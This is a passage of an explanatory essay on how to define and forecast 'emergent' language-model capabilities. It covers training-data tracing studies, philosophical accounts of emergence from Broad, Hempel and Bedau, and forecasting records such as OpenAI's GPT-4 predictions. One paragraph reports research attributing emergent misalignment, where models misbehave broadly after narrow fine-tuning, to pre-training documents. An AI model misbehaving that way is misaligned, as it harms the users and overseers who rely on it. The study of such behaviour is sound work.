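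Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The lack of a match is even weaker evidence that the model didn't learn the step from its training data, because it could have learned it from text that worded it differently. Exact search can therefore find evidence against emergence under Definition 3.5 but cannot establish it.

Another approach is to count what followed each passage in the training data. If "once upon a" occurs a thousand times and "time" follows 990 of them, a model that had memorised the data perfectly would give "time" a probability of 99 per cent. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares such counts with the predictions of Pythia models. The two matched almost perfectly for about 20 per cent of a sample chosen to cover passages of different lengths and frequencies,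 but differed greatly for many others. The method also can't be applied to passages that never occur in the data, which is the case that matters most for Definition 3.5. Izzo writes that a precise account of where capabilities come from in the data "remains elusive".

All of these methods need access to the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for the origins of models' tendency to misbehave broadly after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. The models' pre-training data were not public, so the analysis used an open collection of similar text. It could identify the kind of document that might be responsible, but could not establish whether the models had seen those documents.

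A builder can make tracing easier by planning for it. *DebugLM* (2026) describes models trained with tags that mark which dataset each example came from. For new answers, these models identified the right dataset more than 95 per cent of the time on average. A builder can use this to decide where to look, but would still have to find out whether anything in the dataset taught the skill.

### Skills kept out on purpose

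Researchers can leave a skill out of the training data beforehand instead of searching the data for it afterwards. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic problems. The problems included single operations and sequences that multiplied and then added, but none that added and then multiplied. They tested the model on 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

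The model solved all 200 by a third of the way through training, while models trained without arithmetic solved none. To see what the skill depended on, Lee and colleagues went back to a copy of the model that could solve only 17 of the problems and continued training with different material removed:

| Material removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random text | 148 |
| Descriptions of the steps in ordinary words | 144 |
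| The steps written as computer code | 139 |
| Isolated facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The worked examples had the same layout as the test, so removing them may have deprived the model of the answer format as well as the arithmetic.

Under Definition 3.5, this capability is emergent if the property is "adding and then multiplying", but not if it is "doing arithmetic in two steps". Either way, it is a poor example of a surprise, because Lee and colleagues designed the test to find out whether the model would learn this combination.

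They also tested a method for tracing the skill to particular pieces of text. Its predictions of the effect of removing some of the text were accurate over short stretches of training, but close to chance over the whole training of a smaller model with 86 million parameters. The ranking of individual pieces of text in one run was almost useless for another run with a different random starting point. Although the researchers had made half the data themselves and knew exactly what they had left out, they could not trace the skill through a full training run with this method.

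A language model trained only on old text provides a more natural test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, decades before the programming language Python existed. The researchers showed models of this kind several Python functions in the prompt and asked for a new one, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models sometimes succeeded, and they improved slowly but steadily as training compute increased.

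The correct programs were modest, each either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing one plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of reversing an operation, an idea people wrote about long before 1931.

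Levine and colleagues say that models trained on old text are free of contamination "by construction", meaning that their data cannot contain the test. But their filter was imperfect: the model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, so some text about computers may have got past it too. French had similarly got past a filter for English in the GPT-2 paper. The Python result is probably the best candidate for Definition 3.5 among these cases, but it doesn't prove that the definition is met.

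Definition 3.5 appeals to builders who want to predict what their next system will do, mainly because the training data exist before the model does. If they search the data and find thousands of demonstrations of a dangerous skill, they have good reason to expect the model to learn it. But they can't tell from the search how well the model will perform, and finding no demonstrations is only weak evidence that it will lack the skill, as the XML files show. The definition also excludes many of the surprises a builder would want to know about. A skill learned from text that nobody noticed, such as GPT-2's French, is not emergent under Definition 3.5, even if it surprised the model's builders.

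### A shorter description that still predicts

The second definition comes from the study of complex systems, which have many interacting parts. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that researchers should call a capability emergent only if they can point to a change in how the network is organised. The change must allow a new description of the network that predicts its behaviour but is much shorter than a list of its weights and activations.

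Producing such a description is called coarse-graining. It replaces many detailed quantities with a few broader ones and discards the rest. The broader quantities "screen off" the details if, once someone knows the former, the latter add almost nothing to the forecast. In symbols, let x be the full state of the system and X the shorter description of it. Screening off means that

P(X later | X now, x now) ≈ P(X later | X now)

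The description also has to predict something worth knowing. If X were just "the system exists", it would satisfy the formula and be useless.

Gases and liquids are the standard physical example. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Describing each one's position and momentum takes six numbers, or about 1.5 × 10²³ for the whole litre. But if a piston slowly halves the volume at constant temperature, the pressure doubles, so an engineer can predict the final pressure from the starting pressure alone. Knowing where every molecule was would not noticeably improve the prediction. Pressure, volume and temperature are the coarse-grained quantities, and Krakauer and colleagues would call the gas law that connects them an effective theory.

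They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation allows a new description.
- Compression: the system forms shorter internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
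- Novel bases: the system finds a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, from which it can represent the regularities in its data.
- Generalisation: what the system acquires for one task helps it with different ones.

Emergence in this sense requires neither a sudden jump nor surprise, since the air in the piston involves neither. A jump is not enough to show emergence either. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once a programmer adds its final control loop. Its performance then leaps, but the improvement is not emergent. They are also not persuaded by double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, because ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern.

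Surprise is no better as a test, in their view, because researchers don't know how much information about the world is already in language. If text describes arithmetic thoroughly enough, a model that learns arithmetic from it should not surprise anyone. They also count flocking as emergent, even though it is now familiar, because a few facts about the whole flock can replace many facts about individual birds.

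### Knowledge-in and knowledge-out

Language models are harder to judge than gases because training adjusts every weight individually. Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex structure. For example, squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage, although nobody designed the atoms to do that. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the structure comes from a complicated environment that the system has adapted to or learned from.

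Emergence is possible in both kinds of system, but good performance is weaker evidence of it in a knowledge-in system. Extensive training may have built the capability piece by piece, much as an engineer would, without the network forming any simpler internal organisation. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to tell whether such an organisation formed.

OthelloGPT is an example of what researchers might look for if they define emergence without reference to what builders foresaw. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Researchers trained a small network only on lists of legal moves, and it learned to predict legal next moves. When they examined its internal activity, they found what looked like a representation of the board, although the training data had never included a board.

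An internal board would be a good coarse-grained description of the network. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. If the network works from such a board, it should make nearly the same predictions after any of those sequences. A researcher could then predict its output from the 64 squares and the player to move, without knowing the earlier moves or any of the weights.

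Krakauer and colleagues think the network's supposed internal board may be emergence through compression, but are not sure. They see only weak evidence that the network uses the board to choose its moves. A later study claimed that the board was instead a large "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb. The case did not involve scale, since nobody was comparing small and large versions of the network.

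Berti and colleagues turn the proposal into three checks: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the mechanism makes the individual weights unnecessary for prediction. OthelloGPT does fairly well on the first check, but the other two remain in dispute. Baherwani and colleagues inserted later attention patterns into an earlier copy of a model, which provides good evidence on the second check, though only for a very simple task. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not yet been tested with these checks.

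### Capabilities of the whole

Havlík also thinks that emergence depends on what happens inside a network, but sets a much less demanding condition. A single artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies a simple function. It cannot recognise a cat or translate a sentence, and Havlík argues that nobody can tell from the behaviour of individual neurons that the whole network will be able to do so. For Havlík, a capability is emergent because it belongs to the whole network and comes from the interaction of its parts. Sudden jumps, surprise and the lack of explicit training may accompany emergence on this view, but they do not define it.

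Havlík compares this with the philosopher Mark Bedau's account of "weak emergence". Bedau studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and called a pattern weakly emergent if nobody could derive it "except by simulation", that is, by running the system. Havlík says that training a neural network is the equivalent of running such a system. One reason is that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can affect the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights again.

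This account explains why reading a network's code doesn't reveal its future skills. Havlík also says that predicting a model's abilities before training is probably impossible, but that doesn't follow, because a forecaster may not need to understand the parts if the whole behaves regularly enough. Havlík points out that physicists found the laws relating pressure, volume and temperature before they could explain them in terms of molecules. Similarly, researchers forecast the loss of a large model from smaller ones without deriving anything from its neurons.

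Havlík's definition also applies to every capability of every large network, including those that everybody expected, so it cannot help a builder decide which ones to worry about. Krakauer and colleagues' definition is more selective. If OthelloGPT relies on a bag of heuristics, its skill at Othello is emergent under Havlík's definition, because no single neuron has it, but probably not under Krakauer and colleagues', because no short description would replace the long list of heuristics.

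In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical definition that also doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. They treat a model's performance as a function of the amount of data, the number of parameters and the number of training steps, and say that emergent intelligence exists only if performance approaches a definite limit as all three grow to infinity. They prove conditions for such a limit and conclude that designs like GPT-2's meet them and designs like GPT-1's do not. The result concerns overall performance in infinitely large models, so a builder cannot use it to predict whether the next finite model will be able to write working attacks on a browser.

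### Many narrow skills

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they define as using coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less". For example, a physicist can apply the inverse square law to gravity, light and sound, whereas someone relying on specialised calculators needs a new one for each problem. They think language models may have emergent capabilities but have not shown emergent intelligence.

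Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human intelligence wouldn't pass this test either. In one experiment, people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it without being told that the story was relevant. Expertise also tends to be narrow. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

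Kilov concludes that experts mostly succeed by accumulating a huge number of specific patterns, and that a machine with millions of separate skills could be generally intelligent in the same way. This affects how much a builder should rely on the test for emergent capabilities, though it doesn't challenge the test itself. If a large stock of special cases can amount to expertise, a model could become dangerously good at hacking without forming a compact internal theory of it. Krakauer and colleagues would not call that skill emergent, but the builder might still not have foreseen it.

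When researchers do find a short description that works, they can make predictions that benchmark scores don't support. Someone who knew that a network used an internal board, for example, could predict its moves in positions that nobody had tested and guess which related tasks it would handle well. But researchers can look for the board only in a network that already exists, so the definition gives no forecast for a model that nobody has trained. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to predict which tasks a model will master simply by growing and which will require a change in its internal structure.

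## Whose prediction counts

Under the foresight-based definition, a capability is emergent only if somebody failed to foresee it, but two people can make very different forecasts about the same model. Philosophers faced a similar problem long before language models, when they argued about whether chemistry and life were emergent, and they chose very different predictors.

### A theory, an archangel and a simulation

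In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that a characteristic of a whole is emergent only relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and a list of the parts' properties. It is emergent if nobody could use the theory to deduce it from those properties alone.

Whether a property counts as emergent depends on which parts, and which properties of those parts, the prediction starts from. The volume of a brick wall follows from the volumes of its bricks but not from the volumes of its molecules. The list of properties must leave out facts such as hydrogen's tendency to form a transparent liquid with oxygen. Otherwise the transparency of water would follow at once, and nothing could be emergent. The choice of theory matters too. If someone dips pieces of copper and zinc into sulphuric acid and joins them with a wire, a current flows. Someone could predict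 that current from the properties of copper, zinc and acid only by using a theory that includes the laws of batteries.

Hempel and Oppenheim therefore defined emergence relative to a body of knowledge instead of an observer's surprise. Whether the current is emergent depends only on whether the theory and the facts imply it. They also mention a simpler definition by the philosopher Paul Henle, which doesn't refer to parts. For Henle, a phenomenon is emergent if nobody could predict it using the theories accepted at the time and the data available before it occurred. His definition suits language models better, because forecasters usually work from smaller models and training data rather than from descriptions of individual neurons.

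GPT-3's ability to add is emergent relative to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues alone, because the formula contains nothing about addition. It might not be emergent relative to a theory that also connected loss on addition problems to the share of sums a model gets right. But Hempel and Oppenheim require that the ability be deduced from the theory, which is hard in this field. A formula fitted to a few hundred models gives an estimate, and even a very good forecaster may only be able to say that a capability is likely.

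The English philosopher C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism & Its Alternatives*, imagined a far more powerful predictor, a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. He used the archangel to separate cases where no general law allows a prediction from cases where people lack the skill to make one. Someone who has never seen a clock can work out how it will behave from its construction and the general laws of springs and wheels. Silver chloride seemed different in 1925 because chemists could not work out its properties from those of silver and chlorine, or from those of other compounds, and had to study a sample. The archangel could predict these properties without a sample if chemistry works like a clock, but not if they are emergent.

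Broad argued that knowing how parts behave separately is never enough to predict the whole, because a predictor also needs a law for how they behave together. Two taps that each fill a tank at a known rate may deliver less than the sum of their rates when both are open, since they may share a pipe. In a language model, people know how the parts combine because they wrote the rules. Broad's archangel could take the code, the training text and the random numbers and deduce every answer the trained model would give. So none of the model's capabilities is emergent in Broad's sense, any more than a clock's are.

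Broad thought that in a mechanistic world the archangel could predict everything except what sensations are like. The archangel could deduce that ammonia dissolves readily in water and how the gas affects the nerves of the nose, but not what it smells like. This exception doesn't matter here, because capabilities are defined by what a system does rather than how anything feels.

Hempel and Oppenheim rejected the idea that chemists can learn about a new substance only from a sample. In 1871 Mendeleev used patterns among the known elements to predict a new one, germanium, and several properties of the element and its compounds. Chemists discovered it in 1886. Mendeleev had filled a gap in a pattern rather than deducing germanium from its particles, as the archangel would have done. Forecasters who extrapolate from smaller models do much the same thing, and their predictions can be useful without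 the archangel's kind of deduction.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) takes a position between these two. It defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the system's parts and from outside conditions, such as the starting state, "but only by simulation". Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads wildly under these rules. The only known way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

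Bedau says that even an ideal calculator, though much faster than a person, would have to work through the system's steps, so the need to do so doesn't come from human weakness. Unlike Broad, he counts such behaviour as predictable in principle, because anyone with the rules and the starting state can run the system and see what it does.

### Whether training is the simulation

One can apply Bedau's definition to a language model by treating the training algorithm as the rule, and the starting parameters and the text as the outside conditions. The large-scale state might be getting at least 80 per cent of three-digit sums right. Deriving that state by simulation then means training the model and testing it. Unlike a simulated storm, which produces no real rain, an exact simulation of a training run produces a trained network that can add if the original could. Havlík therefore suggests reading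 "simulation" here as realisation, meaning that people learn what the model can do by bringing about the capability itself.

A builder that derives a capability by running the model has already built it, so the derivation comes too late to be a forecast. A shortcut may exist that nobody has found. Bedau admits he has no proof that there isn't one, even for the R pentomino, and bases his claim on experience with such systems.

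However, people can also foresee something without deriving it exactly, as another of Bedau's examples shows. A glider is a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. Nobody can generally tell whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider without running the pattern. But someone who runs many random patterns can count how often gliders appear and estimate the probability that a new pattern will produce one. Forecasters can similarly use smaller models to predict what a larger one will do. A capability can therefore be weakly emergent and still be foreseen.

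Bedau's account relies on computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run them. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues that irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction, meaning prediction that covers every case, reaches indefinitely far ahead or is unlimited in precision. For example, no single program can determine, for every other program and input, whether that program will ever stop, but many programs could each give the right answer for a large class of cases.

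Scientific predictions are never perfect, so if Bedau's supporters insist on perfection, every physical process counts as emergent. If they accept ordinary standards instead, whether something is predictable depends partly on the goals and abilities of whoever is predicting, which Bedau wanted to avoid.

Other philosophers dispute whether Bedau's definition was ever independent of observers. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) concludes that the answer depends on whether the formal theories an observer may use are restricted. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* describes the objection that a definition based on what people cannot derive is only about their knowledge, and defends a reading on which it is about the world. Even if that defence succeeds, it does not settle how likely a capability should have seemed to anyone before training.

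### Filling in the blanks

A claim that nobody foresaw a capability is incomplete until it specifies:

- the capability and pass mark: the task, the conditions and the score required;
- the system: which model, with what training and which tools;
- the predictor: the person, group or method whose forecast counts;
- the evidence: what the predictor could examine;
- the method: how the predictor gets from the evidence to a forecast, and how much computation that may use;
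- the date of the forecast;
- the threshold: the probability below which the capability counts as unforeseen.

This list supplies details that existing definitions omit, though no research field has adopted it as a standard. Rogers and Luccioni's Definition 3.6, for example, identifies the developers as the predictor but gives no date or probability. Cariani's definition includes an observer's model but no threshold. Krakauer and colleagues point out that many claims of emergence assume the capabilities are unexpected "given the training data and the models' size", which identifies the evidence but not the predictor or method. They add that it is very difficult to pinpoint which capabilities are surprising.

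The capability is emergent for the chosen predictor if the system reaches the pass mark and the predictor had, on that date, given that result a probability p below the threshold θ.

An invented example shows how much a definition based on builders' predictions leaves open. A company starts training a model on 1 March. The capability in question is repairing at least 70 per cent of 300 faulty computer programs, with one attempt at each and no internet access. The finished model repairs 74 per cent.

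An outsider knows only that the company's last two models scored 8 and 15 per cent, and extends that trend to give the new model a 2 per cent chance of passing. The builder has also trained several small models. They can hardly repair anything, but their loss on the correct repairs is falling, so the builder puts the chance at 15 per cent. A year later, an analyst opens the builder's files from 1 March and finds that the small models were improving quickly on an easier set of faults, which nobody had looked at. The analyst arrives at 30 per cent using only methods known on 1 March, and at 75 per cent using a better method published that autumn.

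| Predictor (invented figures) | Probability | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 2% | emergent | emergent | emergent |
| Builder | 15% | foreseen | emergent | emergent |
| Analyst, methods of 1 March | 30% | foreseen | foreseen | emergent |
| Analyst, later method | 75% | foreseen | foreseen | foreseen |

All four rows concern one model and one test score. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the builder and the analyst disagree about the label even though they agree about what the model can do. The threshold should probably depend on what is at stake. A company might reasonably prepare for a 5 per cent chance that its model can attack power stations but ignore a 5 per cent chance that it plays good chess.

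The analyst also has an unfair advantage in knowing that the model passed. A fairer test would apply the same method to some skills that the model acquired and some that it did not, without telling the analyst which were which. If the method gave 75 per cent to nearly all of them, its success with program repair would be little evidence that it can predict what a model will learn.

The result also doesn't show that the builder's forecast was bad, since things with a 15 per cent chance happen about one time in seven. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two weather forecasters who make the same calls and are right 60 per cent of the time. One is always 60 per cent confident and the other 90 per cent. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 for perfect to 2 for the worst possible, the first gets 0.48 and the second 0.66. A builder could score its forecasts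 the same way if it recorded enough of them.

### Predictability relative to a budget

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the predictor into a formula. The paper proposes a framework for forecasting any measurable result of using an AI system, such as its accuracy or safety, and defines unpredictability as

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | H), v)], taken over all forecasters p̂ in F_b

Here V is the result to forecast and v is what happens. H is the available history of systems, tasks, users and results. F_b is the set of forecasters that stay within a budget b, which may limit computation, data or time. S is a penalty for error, such as the Brier score, and E is the average over cases. Q is the average error of the best forecaster within the budget. Q for the same system can vary widely with the set of forecasters.

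The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's success depends mainly on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, so simple forecasters can predict each from that one fact. They need both facts to predict two more systems, and the last two remain hard for them to predict even with both. A buyer who knew only the average could not tell the six systems apart.

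For example, results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition between artificial agents, were used to forecast whether an agent would pass a given navigation test. The forecasts were measured by Brier score, where lower is better. Always predicting the most common outcome scored 0.453, while using each agent's own average scored 0.176. Adding the size, distance and position of the reward lowered the score to 0.154, and using every recorded feature of the test lowered it to 0.148. The agents were the same throughout, so only the evidence and the forecasting method explain the difference.

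The framework allows a person, the system itself or a separate program to estimate the system's chance of success. In an experiment with four versions of GPT-3 that reformatted data, a small separate program predicted which items each version would get wrong. Rejecting items to which the program gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better guide, but using it required running GPT-3 on every item.

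These experiments concern systems that already existed. A builder who wants a forecast before training a model cannot ask that model how confident it is. The framework covers this harder case under "hypotheticality", the ability to make forecasts about systems that nobody has built or seen, with scaling laws as an example.

### Careless builders and better forecasters

If a capability counts as emergent when the builder didn't predict it, a careless company will have more emergent capabilities than a careful one with the same model. That is acceptable as a record of what each company knew, but calling a capability emergent would be a poor excuse for failing to predict it.

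If the careless company made no forecast, p is undefined. This case is better recorded separately from a wrong forecast because the two call for different remedies. A company that forecast wrongly should look for the mistake in its evidence or method, while one that made no forecast needs to consider more questions and test its models more openly.

When builders get better at forecasting, later capabilities no longer count as emergent, even though no model has changed. As with flocking, this is puzzling only if people leave out the date of the prediction. On 1 March, the hypothetical builder gave program repair a 15 per cent chance, and forecasting methods discovered later don't change that.

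People inside one company can disagree as well. Suppose three engineers give a capability a 5, 10 and 60 per cent chance, and only the third has seen the training data. Their average is 25 per cent and their median is 10 per cent, so with a threshold of 20 per cent, the company foresaw the capability by the average but not by the median. An official forecast would settle which number counts, but it could hide that the best-informed person was right.

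Claims about what "the developers" expected need checking. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, writes that the wide range of abilities in language models surprised even their developers, and cites the GPT-3 paper. But in that paper Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 as a test of whether learning from a prompt would improve with scale. Nolfi's claim is more convincing about particular skills, such as working out what a character in a story believes, than about the general ability to learn many tasks by predicting text.

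### Some ability, this ability, and when

Nolfi separates two things a forecaster might predict: the specific abilities a model of a certain size will develop from a certain amount of text, and the full set of abilities language models could ever develop. A forecaster can do well at one and badly at the other.

Suppose a builder lists 100 harmful skills and gives each an independent 3 per cent chance of appearing in the next model. The probability that at least one appears is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Yet if a skill counts as foreseen only when the builder gave it at least a 20 per cent chance, any skill on the list that appears will count as unforeseen. Ganguli and colleagues were in a similar position when they expected new and harmful skills but could not say which. Such a builder has good reason to test widely, even though it has no particular reason to test for any one skill.

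Nolfi suggests that the set of abilities a language model can acquire is limited. People shaped language with their own cognitive abilities, so a model that learns to predict human text should need only the abilities of the people who wrote it. Nolfi contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strategies people had not known. AlphaZero could learn from the results of its own moves, whereas a model in pre-training learns only from existing text.

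Builders now also reward models for correct answers after pre-training. That is a form of trial and error, so by Nolfi's reasoning the limit need not apply to the finished model. Even for pre-training, the hypothesis does little to help a builder worried about danger. Human abilities include fraud, forgery and breaking into computers, and a builder cannot predict whether its next model will have a skill just from knowing that humans have it. Nolfi also accepts that a model could outperform any one person by combining the knowledge and skills of many, and that the limit would not settle whether models are safe.

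Foreseeing a capability is also different from foreseeing when it will arrive. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that one of a company's next five models will be able to repair programs, and thinks each is equally likely to be the first. The chance for the next model is then 18 per cent. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the capability counts as unforeseen if it arrives in that model, despite the forecaster's overall confidence. If the first four models lack it, the chance for the fifth rises to 0.18/0.28, or 64 per cent, and the same capability would count as foreseen if it arrived then.

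The list therefore has to specify a system as well as a capability. When Wei and colleagues named checkmate in one move as a candidate for future emergence, they foresaw that some model might learn to find it, but not which one. Knowing the order in which models learn skills can narrow down which models to consider. Nolfi notes that in the BIG-bench results, models learned to identify checkmates only after they became good at telling legal moves from illegal ones. A builder whose small models still make illegal moves could reasonably expect checkmate to come later, but would not know how much later.

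### Builder, best available forecast or ideal reasoner

The best reason to use the actual builder's prediction is that it affects what the builder does. A company that gives a skill a 2 per cent chance of appearing will probably not test for it, design safeguards against it or warn anyone. An outsider's forecast, however accurate, doesn't change this if nobody at the company has read it. What the builder expected is also a historical fact that can be established from a dated record, such as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance on part of a coding benchmark.

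The best available forecast is the one that a capable forecaster would have made from the builder's evidence, using the methods of the time. Henle's definition comes close to this. The main advantage of this standard is that a builder cannot make a capability count as emergent by neglecting to forecast it. It also separates capabilities that nobody could have foreseen from those that somebody should have, which matters to anyone deciding whether to criticise a company or pay for better research. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies a similar standard to liability, which it says depends on whether harm was predictable by "any available and conceivable diligent method", not on whether it was predictable by the designers.

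People's forecasts can be much worse than the best ones their evidence would allow. The same paper describes research in which people's estimates of a question's difficulty predicted where language models fail, yet people made poor use of those estimates when deciding which answers to reject.

Deciding what was available to the forecaster is difficult. If the forecaster may use as much computation as the training run, the best forecast comes from training a copy of the model and testing it, and almost nothing would be emergent. The budget b in the formula for Q prevents this. An analyst might allow 1 per cent of the computation planned for the model, together with methods published before the forecast. Any such limit is partly arbitrary, but analysts can state it openly and all apply the same one.

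An ideal reasoner makes no mistakes and overlooks nothing, so its forecast doesn't depend on anyone's diligence, skill or imagination. But if it has the code, the data and the random numbers, it is Broad's archangel and can predict every capability, so none is emergent. The formula for Q gives the same result, because unpredictability is zero when everything is deterministic and the forecaster may use any computable function.

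The ideal reasoner is more useful if we assume it knows everything except the random numbers. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with different random seeds, and before any one run even this reasoner could give only a probability of success. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The best possible forecast is 70 per cent, and its average squared error is still 0.21. More careful forecasting cannot reduce this uncertainty, but a different plan, such as training a larger model, might.

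Nobody can consult an ideal reasoner, however, and its prediction has little to do with whether a company was ready. For most purposes, reporting both the builder's forecast and the best available one is more useful. In the invented example, the builder forecast 15 per cent, while the analyst reached 30 per cent using only methods available on 1 March. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the capability was unforeseen but foreseeable, which readers could not tell from the word "emergent" alone.

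Working out the best available forecast requires checking the track record of the forecasting methods as well as searching the builder's files. The analyst's 30 per cent estimate deserves attention only if the methods available on 1 March had been reliable, meaning that skills estimated to have a 30 per cent chance of appearing had appeared about three times in ten.

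## How well capabilities have been predicted before training

Few people have published enough dated forecasts of new capabilities for anyone to check them in this way. People recorded some forecasts before the results came in, but there are many more backtests, in which researchers fit a curve to weak models and see how closely it predicts the results of stronger models that already exist. Backtests are weaker evidence than recorded forecasts because researchers can try several curves or tasks and report only the ones that work. A curve fitted to all the models at once is weaker still, since it shows only that the scores followed a pattern somebody might have noticed beforehand.

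### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts by a builder. GPT-4 was too large to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI developed training methods that behaved consistently across model sizes. The company then used small models to forecast GPT-4's final loss and its results on part of a programming benchmark.

For the loss, OpenAI took models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the formula

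L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute OpenAI used. The test text was OpenAI's own source code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without looking at partial results. The forecast was very accurate.

The benchmark was HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

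−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

with α and k positive. The logarithm makes progress visible in small models, since an improvement from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent counts as much as one from 10 to 100. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded these forecasts before training ended, using only information available before training started.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

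These forecasts were good but limited in scope. The method works only if small models solve each problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It can't handle problems that every small model fails, which is where a forecast would help most. It also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, while most users care about the ordinary average. If a model solves one problem in 90 per cent of attempts and another in 0.1 per cent, its ordinary average is about 45 per cent, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 3 per cent.

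OpenAI also gave an example of a capability that was hard to predict. On hindsight neglect, the test of whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from those models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Rogers and Luccioni point out that OpenAI knew in advance which benchmark it would forecast and had deliberately made its training predictable. Its thousandfold extrapolation was therefore for a benchmark it had chosen and prepared for. Nobody had prepared the BIG-bench tasks this way, and according to Wei, researchers could not extrapolate performance on some of them even from models half the size. OpenAI also published no forecast for a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10 per cent and GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 per cent.

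OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Meta later forecast benchmark scores for Llama 3.

### Outside forecasters

Outsiders usually predict the best score that any system will reach by a given date. To do this well, they have to guess both what builders will try and what training will produce.

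In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. One question asked about MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored 6.9 per cent, and the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022. The result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, another benchmark, they expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was about 68. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) notes that the forecasters had given such high scores very low probabilities on both benchmarks.

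Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. It is a less convincing explanation for the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit, and the group gave about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3 per cent. A system reached that score in 2022. Steinhardt had also been surprised, in 2021, that the Hypermind forecasters expected a score above 50 per cent by 2025.

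The system that scored 50.3 per cent was Google's Minerva, and its results came out on the day the question closed. If they had come out a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7 per cent, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Google had also trained Minerva further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The outsiders' forecasts were therefore wrong partly because they did not foresee Google's decision to do this training, and someone at Google who knew of the plan could reasonably have expected a higher score.

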